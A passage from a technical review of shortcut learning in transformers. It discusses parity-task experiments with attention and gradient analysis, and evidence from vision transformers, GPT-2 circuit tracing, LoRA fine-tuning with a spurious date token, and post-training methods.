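The shortcut is always right in one of the two test sets and always wrong in the other, so a network that uses only the shortcut scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. Chou and Hoang trained each combination of settings from 30 random starts for 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted a run as generalising if it reached 100 per cent on the second test set at any point. The table gives the percentage of runs that generalised.

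| Network | Largest number, r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | First number, r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 7 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 67 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 | 0 | 67 | 77 |

With 30 runs, an observed rate of 77 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 59 and 88 per cent, and an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so chance can't explain the difference between one and two layers at r = 0.9.

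At r = 0.9, both the one-layer and the two-layer networks soon came to rely on the shortcut, scoring almost 100 per cent on the test set where it was right and almost zero on the set where it was wrong. Nearly all the one-layer networks kept these scores. In most of the two-layer networks, accuracy on the second set later rose to 100 per cent, in some runs after a few hundred epochs and in others after more than 10,000, while accuracy on the first set stayed high.

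A one-layer, one-head network can represent the true rule, since ten of the 30 runs learned it at r = 0.5 with the largest-number shortcut. Training is therefore the reason all 30 runs failed at r = 0.9. The failure may not be permanent, because 15,000 epochs is too short to tell whether the runs are stuck for good or on a very long plateau like the one in the four-token model.

With stronger weight decay (0.4 instead of 0.1), 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100 per cent at r = 0.9, but 15 of them then fell back to near-shortcut performance. Only six of the 30 networks (20 per cent) kept the true rule, though all 21 count as generalising under the definition.

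### Where attention went

Chou and Hoang measured how closely each head's attention scores follow the size of the numbers, where 1 means that a larger number always gets a higher score. They also measured how well each head's output separates odd numbers from even ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. The table covers the largest-number shortcut, and its middle column includes only runs that generalised.

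| | 1 layer, 1 head, r = 0.9 | 2 layers, 2 heads, r = 0.9 | 2 layers, 2 heads, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for large numbers, peak | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.295 |
| Preference for large numbers, end of training | 0.971 | 0.682 | 0.217 |
| Odd–even separation, when that preference peaked | 0.741 | 0.800 | 0.290 |
| Odd–even separation, later | 0.628 | 0.864 | 0.284 |

At r = 0.9, networks of both depths learned to pick out the largest number about equally well. Only the generalising networks later lost much of that preference. They finished with an average of 0.224 of their attention on the largest number, compared with 0.623 for two-layer, two-head networks that did not generalise. Equal attention to the five numbers would give each 0.2, which suits a rule that needs all of them. Chou and Hoang point out that this is only an association. They measured attention on one sequence per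 test set, and did not test whether forcing attention away from the largest number would make a network generalise.

The one-layer, one-head networks put 0.987 of their attention on the largest number, which left at most about 0.003 for each of the other four. The gradient on the content of those four was therefore roughly 60 times weaker than under equal attention, even before accounting for smaller residuals. The softmax prolonged the plateau in the four-token model in the same way.

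Networks can get stuck on the first-number shortcut without concentrating their attention on the first number. At r = 0.9, the one-layer, one-head networks never gave it more than about 0.10 of their attention on average, yet only two of 30 generalised. Chou and Hoang suggest that these networks implement the shortcut through their embeddings instead. But when they switched off attention in the stuck networks, accuracy on the examples where the shortcut is wrong rose by 42 percentage points, from near zero to close to chance, so much of the shortcut still depended on the attention layer. A small attention weight on the first number, combined with a large value score, would explain both findings.

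### Does saturation free the network?

Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the shortcut saturates on the majority examples, so the minority examples become the main source of the gradient. In a two-layer network, this amplified minority gradient can train the second layer on the true rule while the first still encodes the shortcut. In a one-layer network, the two rules compete for the same parameters, which end up encoding the shortcut.

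To measure the amplification, they divided the length of the average gradient on examples where the shortcut is wrong by its length on examples where it is right. The shortcut-only state of the four-token model gives a prediction for this ratio. A network in that state has calibrated confidence, with residuals of 1 − r on the majority and r on the minority. If the gradients are otherwise about equally long, the ratio is

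r / (1 − r)

| Network | r | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | 9 | 8.84 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.9 | 9 | 10.6 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.9 | 9 | 26.7 (median 12.1) |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 9 | 16.8 |

The one-layer, one-head networks match the prediction closely, which is also evidence that they had not memorised many exceptions. The kind of memorisation Bayat and colleagues describe lets the shortcut keep growing. If the margins reached 4 on new majority examples and −4 on new minority examples, the ratio would be about 55.

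The close match also reveals a problem with the explanation, because amplification alone can't move the network off the shortcut. In the shortcut-only state, the two groups' total gradients on the shortcut cancel. At r = 0.9, each minority example has nine times the gradient of a majority example, but there are only a ninth as many minority examples. The one-layer networks had the full ninefold amplification and still relied on the shortcut.

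As in the four-token model, a change that helps both groups at once, such as a first step towards the true rule, can free the network. The total gradient in such a direction is proportional to 2r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.5, so if nothing else differed, the network would learn the true rule faster from balanced data.

The higher ratios in two-layer networks could result from learning the true rule. If a network has partly learned that rule but the shortcut still raises the margin on majority examples and lowers it on minority examples, the shortcut's contribution stops changing when the two groups' total gradients on it cancel, which again gives a ratio of r / (1 − r). A ratio well above 9 suggests that the minority's total gradient is now larger and the shortcut is already shrinking. Chou and Hoang think the reorganisation also reduces the majority gradient.

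### Why two-layer networks fail without a shortcut

At r = 0.5, none of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks generalised. They failed to learn the sum rule at all. Shortcut reliance can't explain this, because the shortcut is right only half the time at this setting, and the networks gave the largest number only 0.08 of their attention.

Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 0.99 and attribute the training failure to the lack of amplification. But r / (1 − r) is 1 at r = 0.5, so that value follows from the balance of the data and is little evidence of why training failed. Amplification is also unnecessary on an easier version of the task. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks generalised at r = 0.5. This version has about 161,000 possible sequences, compared with 3.2 million in the original.

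The sum rule is hard to learn because knowing any four of the five numbers doesn't help predict the label, so gradient descent gets little signal from partial solutions. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers on a similar task with strings of 18 bits, where the label depends on whether a hidden set of nine bits contains an odd number of ones. With 2,400 training examples, a network memorised the data, reaching 99.3 per cent accuracy in training but 53.7 per cent on new examples. With 80,000 examples, training accuracy was still only 50.6 per cent after 10,000 steps, but both accuracies reached 100 per cent after 100,000 steps. Low accuracy on new examples can therefore mean either memorisation, if training accuracy is high, or very slow learning, if training accuracy is also low.

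Finding the parity of a sum is a simple case of modular addition, which means finding a sum's remainder after division by a fixed number. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) reports that on large versions of this task, even the training loss does not fall within practical limits unless training favours easier examples. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), a transformer adding 16 numbers modulo 257 got 1.3 per cent of answers nearly right with ordinary training. Changing the mix of training examples and the loss raised this to 99.8 per cent.

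A shortcut that is usually right may help similarly by teaching part of the true rule. A network must learn which numbers are odd to use the parity of the largest number. It needs the same knowledge to find the parity of the sum, because the sum is odd exactly when an odd number of the five numbers are odd. At r = 0.5, learning the parity of any single number does not improve the network's predictions. Odd–even separation was 0.800 at r = 0.9, where the shortcut was strongest, but only 0.290 at r = 0.5, which fits this account. One-layer networks also learned to separate odd from even at r = 0.9, so this knowledge is not enough by itself to learn the true rule.

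This would also explain why Qiu and colleagues found the opposite effect of r. Their shortcut and intended feature depended on separate bits, so learning one did not help the network learn the other. Their networks also had no attention, which could have contributed to the difference.

Alternatively, any strong early signal may help, even one unrelated to the task. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that networks without attention learned parity faster after first training on a small data set with random labels. Chance patterns in the small set made the output layer's weights grow, which sped up learning in the layer below. Two-layer transformers trained on a steady supply of new examples also learned parity faster when their query and key matrices started at eight times the usual scale, or had a learning rate 3.6 times that of the other weights. Chou and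 Hoang's two-layer networks might therefore succeed at r = 0.5 without a shortcut if they had different starting weights.

Putting the shortcut in a sixth token unrelated to the five numbers could separate these explanations. The shortcut would still saturate and provide an early signal, but the network would not learn from it which numbers are odd. If two-layer networks then generalised no more often at r = 0.9 than at 0.5, the benefit in the original task probably came from learning which numbers are odd, which both rules use.

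### Three possible labels

Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment, this time using the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 as the label. The shortcut is the remainder when the first or the largest number is divided by 3. It is uninformative at r = 1/3, but at r = 0.15 it is wrong so often that it helps to rule out an answer. The table again gives the percentage of runs that generalised.

| Network | First number, r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.5 | Largest number, r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.5 |
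|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 23 | 37 | 37 | 27 | 7 | 50 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 30 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 83 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 93 | 0 | 90 | 27 | 3 | 17 |

With the first-number shortcut, two-layer networks generalised only when the shortcut was informative, meaning it was right unusually often or unusually rarely. Either saturation or shared knowledge could produce this pattern. With the largest-number shortcut, a single layer with one head did best, at 50 per cent. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal and describe the benefit of depth as the finding least likely to apply in other settings.

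They also caution that all their networks are small, their tasks are artificial, and runs with the same settings can generalise thousands of epochs apart. They did not test methods that correct for shortcuts, such as giving minority examples more weight, so the results do not show that leaving a data set unbalanced works better than those methods.

### More heads

A second head seemed to help the two-layer networks. At r = 0.9 with the largest-number shortcut, the first head that clearly supported correct answers on both test sets appeared at epoch 960 on average in two-head networks and at epoch 3,226 in one-head networks. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head learns the shortcut, which leaves the other free to learn the true rule. Any such division is temporary, because 96 to 100 per cent of all heads supported both test sets by the time a network generalised. A second head helped the one-layer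 networks little. At r = 0.9, nine of the 30 one-layer networks with two heads developed a head that supported both test sets, but only one generalised.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how attention heads come to differ. In their task, the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. In a one-layer transformer, all the heads first attended to the most important group. Then one head moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third.

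For a simplified regression version trained by gradient flow, one theorem shows that identical heads all converge to the most important position. In an experiment that started with identical heads, the network never learned a second pattern. If the heads start with differences of a small size ε, the theorem guarantees that they stay close for a time proportional to log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the guaranteed time. Another theorem shows that a head that has begun to move away can converge to the second position. While that head still gives some attention to the first position, the other heads adjust their values to cancel the unwanted part of its output.

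If a shortcut has the strongest early signal, extra heads are therefore likely to learn it first too. One may later move to the intended token if that token still reduces the error. In Yüksel and colleagues' task, each group contributes separately to the answer, so a second head has something to learn. In the sum task, none of the other four numbers helps by itself once the network uses the shortcut, which may be why a second head helped the one-layer networks so little. Yüksel and colleagues' data contain no examples in which the most important group points to the wrong answer, so their theorems do not show how minority examples would affect a head's move to the intended token.

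With smaller training sets, the networks also learned fewer of the patterns before they began to overfit. A network with enough heads could therefore still learn only the shortcut if it had too few examples.

### Depth and the choice of examples

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected by a path of links. Two-layer models were almost perfect on random graphs like those in training, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains. The models had learned the shortcut that two points with many links each are probably connected, and adding layers did not solve the problem.

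For a simplified transformer with ReLU attention instead of softmax, Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can trace paths of up to 3^L links, or nine links for two layers. Training graphs with longer paths strengthen the shortcut, because the model can't solve them by tracing paths. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs, standard transformers learned the correct method too. The benefit of depth thus depends on whether the network can solve its training examples without the shortcut.

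A forum post about the majority task also shows that the choice of training data matters. The author trained one-layer, one-head transformers to decide whether most of the tokens in a string are ones. Each token is weak evidence for the label, so gradient descent has a signal from the start. Accuracy averaged 95.5 per cent after training on strings of odd length, but 70.9 per cent after training on strings of even length. About 22 per cent of the even-length strings were ties, which the author had labelled 0. Without the ties, accuracy was 95.8 per cent, even when one label made up 65 per cent of the data. The harm came from the ties, which have no correct answer, and label imbalance alone had no effect.

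The optimiser also mattered. With one-number embeddings, a model trained with Adam on strings of 11 tokens worked on strings of 301, while one trained with SGD performed no better than chance. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that, on Boolean data with a planted shortcut, models trained with Adam learned more of the intended feature than those trained with SGD, which relied heavily on the shortcut.

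Changing the loss can sometimes stop a transformer from relying on a simpler rule. In *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), random errors in the training inputs made a simple wrong rule almost as accurate as the true one. Transformers settled on the simple rule unless the loss penalized rules whose output rarely changes when one input bit changes. Chou and Hoang's shortcut is such a rule, because its output usually stays the same after a small change to any number but the largest, whereas adding 1 to any of the five numbers changes the parity of their sum. The penalty worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and it typically failed in a task where the simple rule was much more accurate than the true one on the noisy training data.

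## Evidence from deep and pretrained models

Most of the proofs concern a single attention layer trained from scratch. Full-sized transformers have many layers and usually start from weights pretrained on a large general data set. Sakamoto and Sato retrained the last attention layer of a pretrained ViT and BERT, and Varre and colleagues compared pretrained language models with softmax and sigmoid attention, but neither group used data with a shortcut. Other researchers have tested larger models on such data, and one recent theorem covers networks with many layers.

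### What the one-layer proofs leave out

Most of the proofs omit five features of ordinary transformers, each of which could make shortcut reliance weaker or stronger.

| Omitted feature | How it could weaken reliance | How it could strengthen reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input | A token that gets little attention in one layer keeps its content, so a later layer can still read it | Once a layer has copied the shortcut's content to other positions, moving attention away from the shortcut token no longer removes it |
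| Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately | They can help build features that depend on several words, such as "not enjoyable" | They can turn a name into a strong signal for one label |
| Many heads | Some heads can attend to the intended token while others attend to the shortcut | All heads may learn the same easy shortcut |
| Pretraining | The network may already recognise the intended feature | It may already recognise the shortcut too |
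| Adaptive optimisers | They speed up learning of a weak intended feature | They speed up memorisation of minority examples |

Pretraining most affects the start of the worked example. In the four-token model, attention could not move until training had begun to change the readouts. If the intended token's readout started at 1 and the shortcut's at 0, the intended token would have an above-average value score on every example and would gain attention from the first step. If these starting values were reversed, attention would at first move towards the shortcut.

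### A theorem for many layers

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive approximate formulas for all the weights of a deep next-token-prediction attention network near the start of training. The network has residual connections and information about token positions, and gradient descent trains all its layers together. It has only one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, and its weights start at or very near zero.

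After s steps with learning rate η, the weights are approximately

output matrix ≈ sη × B

value matrix ≈ C(s, 2) η² × ΦᵀBᵀ

attention matrix ≈ [3 C(s, 4) + 2 C(s, 3)] η⁴ × Q

where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the s steps. B records how often each token directly follows another, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary. Φ records which tokens tend to appear earlier in the text before a given token. Q combines these statistics to measure how well an earlier token helps predict the token after the current one. In a collection of children's stories, B links "red" to "truck", and Φ links "fish" to "pond".

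The gradient on the values contains the output matrix, so the values cannot change until the second step. The gradient on the attention matrix contains both the output and value matrices, so attention changes last, as in the four-token model, and not before the third step.

The theorem applies for at most

min(1/(12L), 5/(8√T)) / η

steps, where L is the number of layers and T is the length of the text in tokens. With 12 layers, 1,024 tokens and η = 0.001, this gives about 7 steps. The theorem also requires L to be at most √T/4, however, so 12 layers need a text of at least 2,304 tokens, for which the limit is still about 7 steps. At 1,024 tokens, it covers up to eight layers, for about 10 steps.

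Attention stays almost uniform during this period. After six steps, the coefficient is 0.006 for the output matrix but less than 10⁻¹⁰ for the attention matrix. In the 12-layer case, the theorem's error bound for attention is more than a thousand times larger than the predicted attention matrix, so experiments are needed to check whether the attention formula is accurate.

The theorem's predictions were very accurate in a three-layer network trained on the children's stories. At a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers only five steps, but Im and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps, and the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.05, the theorem does not cover even one step, but the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, by which time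 the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

Pythia-1.4B is a language model with many heads and feed-forward layers. Early in its training, the relationships between tokens in its embeddings closely matched the predictions in every layer, and those in its attention weights did so in every layer but the first. The match weakened later, starting with the earlier layers.

These statistics do not distinguish intended tokens from shortcuts. If praise often follows the name "Spielberg" in the training text, Φ records that association just as it records the link between "fish" and "pond". Every layer starts by learning the same associations, so adding layers does not prevent shortcut learning at this stage. This agrees with Chou and Hoang's experiments, in which two-layer networks also learned the shortcut first and most stopped relying on it only later.

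Im and colleagues then removed the predicted component from one weight matrix at a time in the three-layer network. The loss rose from 5.349 to at most 5.361 for the attention matrices, to between 6.19 and 6.53 for the value matrices, and to 8.29 for the output matrix, worse than guessing uniformly. A shortcut learned this early would therefore probably act mainly through the value and output matrices.

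### Vision transformers and image backgrounds

In an early study of full-sized models, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal and Li (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image networks on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, and 184 show a land bird on water. The table gives test accuracy (%) on the worst-classified group for two sizes of pretraining data.

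| Network | Uses attention | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Yes | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| DeiT-III-Base | Yes | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| BiT R50x3 | No | 60.3 | 80.5 |

More pretraining data helped all four networks. Attention alone gave no clear advantage, since Swin-Base did worse than ConvNeXt-B when pretrained on the smaller dataset and better when pretrained on the larger one.

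All of these networks classified every training image correctly, including the minority images. Swin-Base with less pretraining had therefore fitted the minority images without learning a rule that worked on new ones, as in Bayat and colleagues' memorisation experiments. When Ghosal and Li kept only a tenth of the training data, which left five water birds on land, the worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Base with more pretraining fell from 82.5 to 60.6 per cent.

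Fine-tuning a small vision transformer for longer improved its accuracy on minority images. The average training loss was near zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on minority images took 40 epochs to level off. Average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, while accuracy on minority images rose until about epoch 50.

Good pretrained features alone were not enough for high accuracy on the worst group. When Ghosal and Li fully fine-tuned a base-sized vision transformer, it reached 89.3 per cent on that group, but it reached 68.3 per cent when they froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top. The smallest version reached 71.7 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.1 per cent with only the classifier trained.

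Chew and colleagues recommend freezing a language model as the simplest of several ways to protect it from shortcuts. They found that fine-tuning distorts the representations of spurious tokens relative to those of genuine ones, so their methods limit how far the representations or the weights can move. Their result is compatible with the vision transformer result if freezing works only when the pretrained features already make the intended distinction easy. The frozen base-sized vision transformer classified only 80.3 per cent of the worst group correctly even on its training images, which suggests that its features did not make the distinction easy.

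Ghosal and Li also combined the attention weights of all layers to see which patches the networks attended to. In the base-sized network, every patch attended most to parts of the bird, such as the beak and claws. On minority images, the smallest network attended most to the background. Ghosal and Li conclude that attention plays a crucial role in robustness, but these results show only a correlation between where a network attends and how robust it is.

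A better test used 11,788 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background, to check directly whether the background affects the prediction, regardless of where the network attends. The base-sized network gave consistent predictions for 93.9 per cent of the pairs.

### Attention weight and influence

The one-layer classifier shows why attention weight and influence can differ. If token k disappears from the input, the softmax shares its attention among the remaining tokens in proportion to their weights. The margin then falls by

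s_k (u_k − ū) / (1 − s_k)

where ū is the average value score before the removal. The difference u_k − ū also appears in the rule for how attention scores change during training. A token with an average value score has no influence on the margin by this measure, however much attention it gets.

In the unfavourable Spielberg review, removing "Spielberg" raises the margin by 1.64 and corrects the answer, while removing "boring" lowers the margin by 0.70. Removing a token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value score of zero would multiply the margin by ten without changing the answer. A token with a weight of only 0.05 can matter more. If its value score is 10 above the average, removing it lowers the margin by 0.53.

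Attention is even harder to interpret in deep networks. By the later layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information that earlier layers copied from other positions. A head that attends to the bird's position may be retrieving information about the background, or later layers may not use the content at that position.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) used a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches, or tokens. To measure each patch's influence, they removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. For each image, they then divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside the labelled object's bounding box by the largest fall from removing a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside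 the box.

They compared three versions of the same architecture on ImageNet. One learned from labels, DINO learned without labels by training one network to match another, and MAE learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. They also calculated the ratio from attention maps and measured how well the two ratios agreed across images.

| | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio, images all three got right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
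| Mean ratio, images at least one got wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with attention-based ratio, images all three got right | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with attention-based ratio, images at least one got wrong | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The training method thus affected reliance on the surroundings even though the architecture was the same. It also affected how strongly attention correlated with measured influence. For the network trained on labels, the attention-based ratio accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in measured influence. With a ratio based on average influence instead of the largest influence, the correlation exceeded 0.8 for DINO but was at most 0.23 for the network trained on labels. Kang and colleagues advise against using attention maps as a substitute for removing tokens.

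A high ratio does not always indicate a shortcut. For the network trained on labels, the class "space bar" had the highest average ratio, 4.99, among correctly classified images. The box covers only one key, but the rest of the keyboard is reasonable evidence that it is a space bar. In other images, the influential patches contained a watermark, which is a clearer case of a spurious token.

Removing patches one at a time can also miss a shortcut that spans many patches. If water covers half the image, removing any one patch of it leaves the cue visible in the others. In the network trained on labels, removing the most influential patch lowered confidence by 0.06 on average, while removing the top 20 together lowered it by 0.20.

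Kang and colleagues checked the results on 4,375 images by adding noise either to the relevant region or to everything else. The noise test and the ratio in the table gave the same answer about which region mattered more in 63 per cent of images for the network trained on labels, and in 77 per cent for DINO. Different interventions can therefore give different results, depending partly on what they remove and what they replace it with.

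### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

Researchers can replace a shortcut in text with a neutral alternative and trace the effect through the network. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with GPT-2 and short extracts from film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some favourable training reviews and another's into some unfavourable ones. At test time, they inserted each name into both kinds of review.

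The names appeared in very few of the 24,862 training reviews. At a frequency of 0.3 per cent, the misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points compared with the original name. At 1 per cent, the network misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. The agreement rate was 1 in most experiments, but when it was 0.8 and each name appeared in 0.1 per cent of the reviews, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

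GPT-2 learned the intended feature well enough to classify ordinary reviews with 77 per cent accuracy, but the shortcut name overrode that feature whenever it appeared. In the four-token model, every example contains a shortcut, so attention to it can prevent the network from learning the intended feature. This cannot explain the GPT-2 result, because more than 99 per cent of the reviews contained no shortcut name and GPT-2 still learned the feature.

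Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find where this happens. They ran GPT-2 on a review with the shortcut name and again with a random name of the same length and gender. They then repeated the first run, replacing the output of one component with its output from the second run. If the replacement changes the prediction substantially, the component carries information about the name.

Three heads in late layers had the largest direct effect on the prediction, especially head 2 in layer 11. This head gave the shortcut name more attention than a random name, and what it copied from the name also pushed the prediction further towards one label, so both the attention weight and the value score had changed. The feed-forward layers had little direct effect, but they supplied the heads with information about the name, with the first feed-forward layer mattering most.

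Eshuijs and colleagues next tested whether this route was sufficient to produce the effect. They ran the network on favourable reviews with a random name, but inserted the signals that the unfavourable actor's name had produced along the route from the first feed-forward layer through the heads. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the review contained the actor's name itself. The route thus reproduced 57 per cent of the effect on favourable reviews, and 69 per cent on unfavourable reviews, where the name raised accuracy. The rest of the effect must have come through other parts of the network.

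Finally, they switched off the shortcut-related heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Review and heads | Favourable actor's name | Original name | Unfavourable actor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, heads on | 97.7 | 82.5 | 62.9 |
| Favourable, heads off | 89.4 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Unfavourable, heads on | 31.6 | 72.5 | 88.7 |
| Unfavourable, heads off | 61.8 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, though the favourable actor's name still lowered accuracy on unfavourable reviews by 11 points. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed, so the network could classify ordinary reviews without these heads. A one-layer, one-head classifier has no other heads to rely on, so switching off its head would remove the intended feature along with the shortcut.

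The experiment covers one small language model and one type of shortcut. Later heads can also compensate for a head that a researcher switches off, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used these results to build a method for detecting shortcuts. For each important head, it multiplies a token's attention weight by how far the token's content would shift the label scores. This is the same product, s_i u_i, as in the one-layer classifier, but computed inside a deep network. The method distinguished shortcut names from random ones more clearly than two standard attribution methods did, although it can also give a high score to a full stop where the network has gathered information from the whole sentence.

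### One token in the fine-tuning data

Larger models are also vulnerable. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the fixed pretrained weights. They modified all the training samples so that a single date token correlated with one class, then counted the resulting predictions.

| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
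|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date token tied to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date token tied to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

When no training sample contradicted the token (r = 1), the model predicted the token's class about 98 per cent of the time or more. Pretraining on general text did not prevent the model from relying on the token. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* reports that one such token can dominate predictions in three model families (Llama 3, OpenELM and Snowflake Arctic) across tests on four data sets.

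According to the project page for *LoRA Users Beware*, the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends only on whether the injected token is present. The prediction counts do not show how much of this reliance comes from the token's attention weight and how much from its value.

Changing the prompt during training can reduce reliance on spurious tokens. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance correlated with the rating, then testing the model with the correlation reversed. Accuracy was much higher when the training prompts told the model to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score. This may be because the model already makes the shortcut's predictions when given that instruction, so the residuals on the majority examples are small and training does little to build the shortcut into the weights.

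*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes blocking part of the weight update. The method first fine-tunes a model with LoRA and extracts one supposedly spurious direction at each place where LoRA changes the weights. It then discards the trained matrices and fine-tunes again without updates in those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the method removes the whole spurious component when the data set is large, and it loses a smaller share of useful learning as the task becomes more complex. A single direction would not fully capture a shortcut that spreads over several directions at one place.

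### Spurious patterns in post-training

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three post-training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, DPO uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and KTO uses judgements about whether an answer is acceptable. They trained each model with each method on nine data sets, with a spurious pattern in either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples, for a total of 162 trained models.

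The table gives average accuracy in per cent with 10 and then 90 per cent spurious data, for five of the nine patterns.

| Task and pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage: every preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Questions about a passage: answers lie only in the last 70 per cent of it | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
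| Questions about a passage: preferred answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Arithmetic: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |

More spurious data sometimes did great harm and sometimes none. But most of these patterns occur in the answers rather than the input, so they differ from a shortcut token that attracts attention. A model can learn to include an unnecessary word and still answer correctly. In the first row, the model probably learns to decline to answer, which lowers accuracy without any misleading token in the question.

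The second row is closest to the attention problem, because a model could learn to look only at the later part of a passage. SFT dropped about 12 points there. Shuieh and colleagues did not measure attention or move the same answer to different places in a passage, so the drop could have another cause.

The comparison of methods is also hard to interpret because the training settings differed. SFT ran for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while KTO and DPO ran for one pass at 0.000005 and 0.000003, respectively. The smaller changes under KTO and DPO could therefore be due to fewer passes and lower learning rates rather than greater resistance to spurious patterns.
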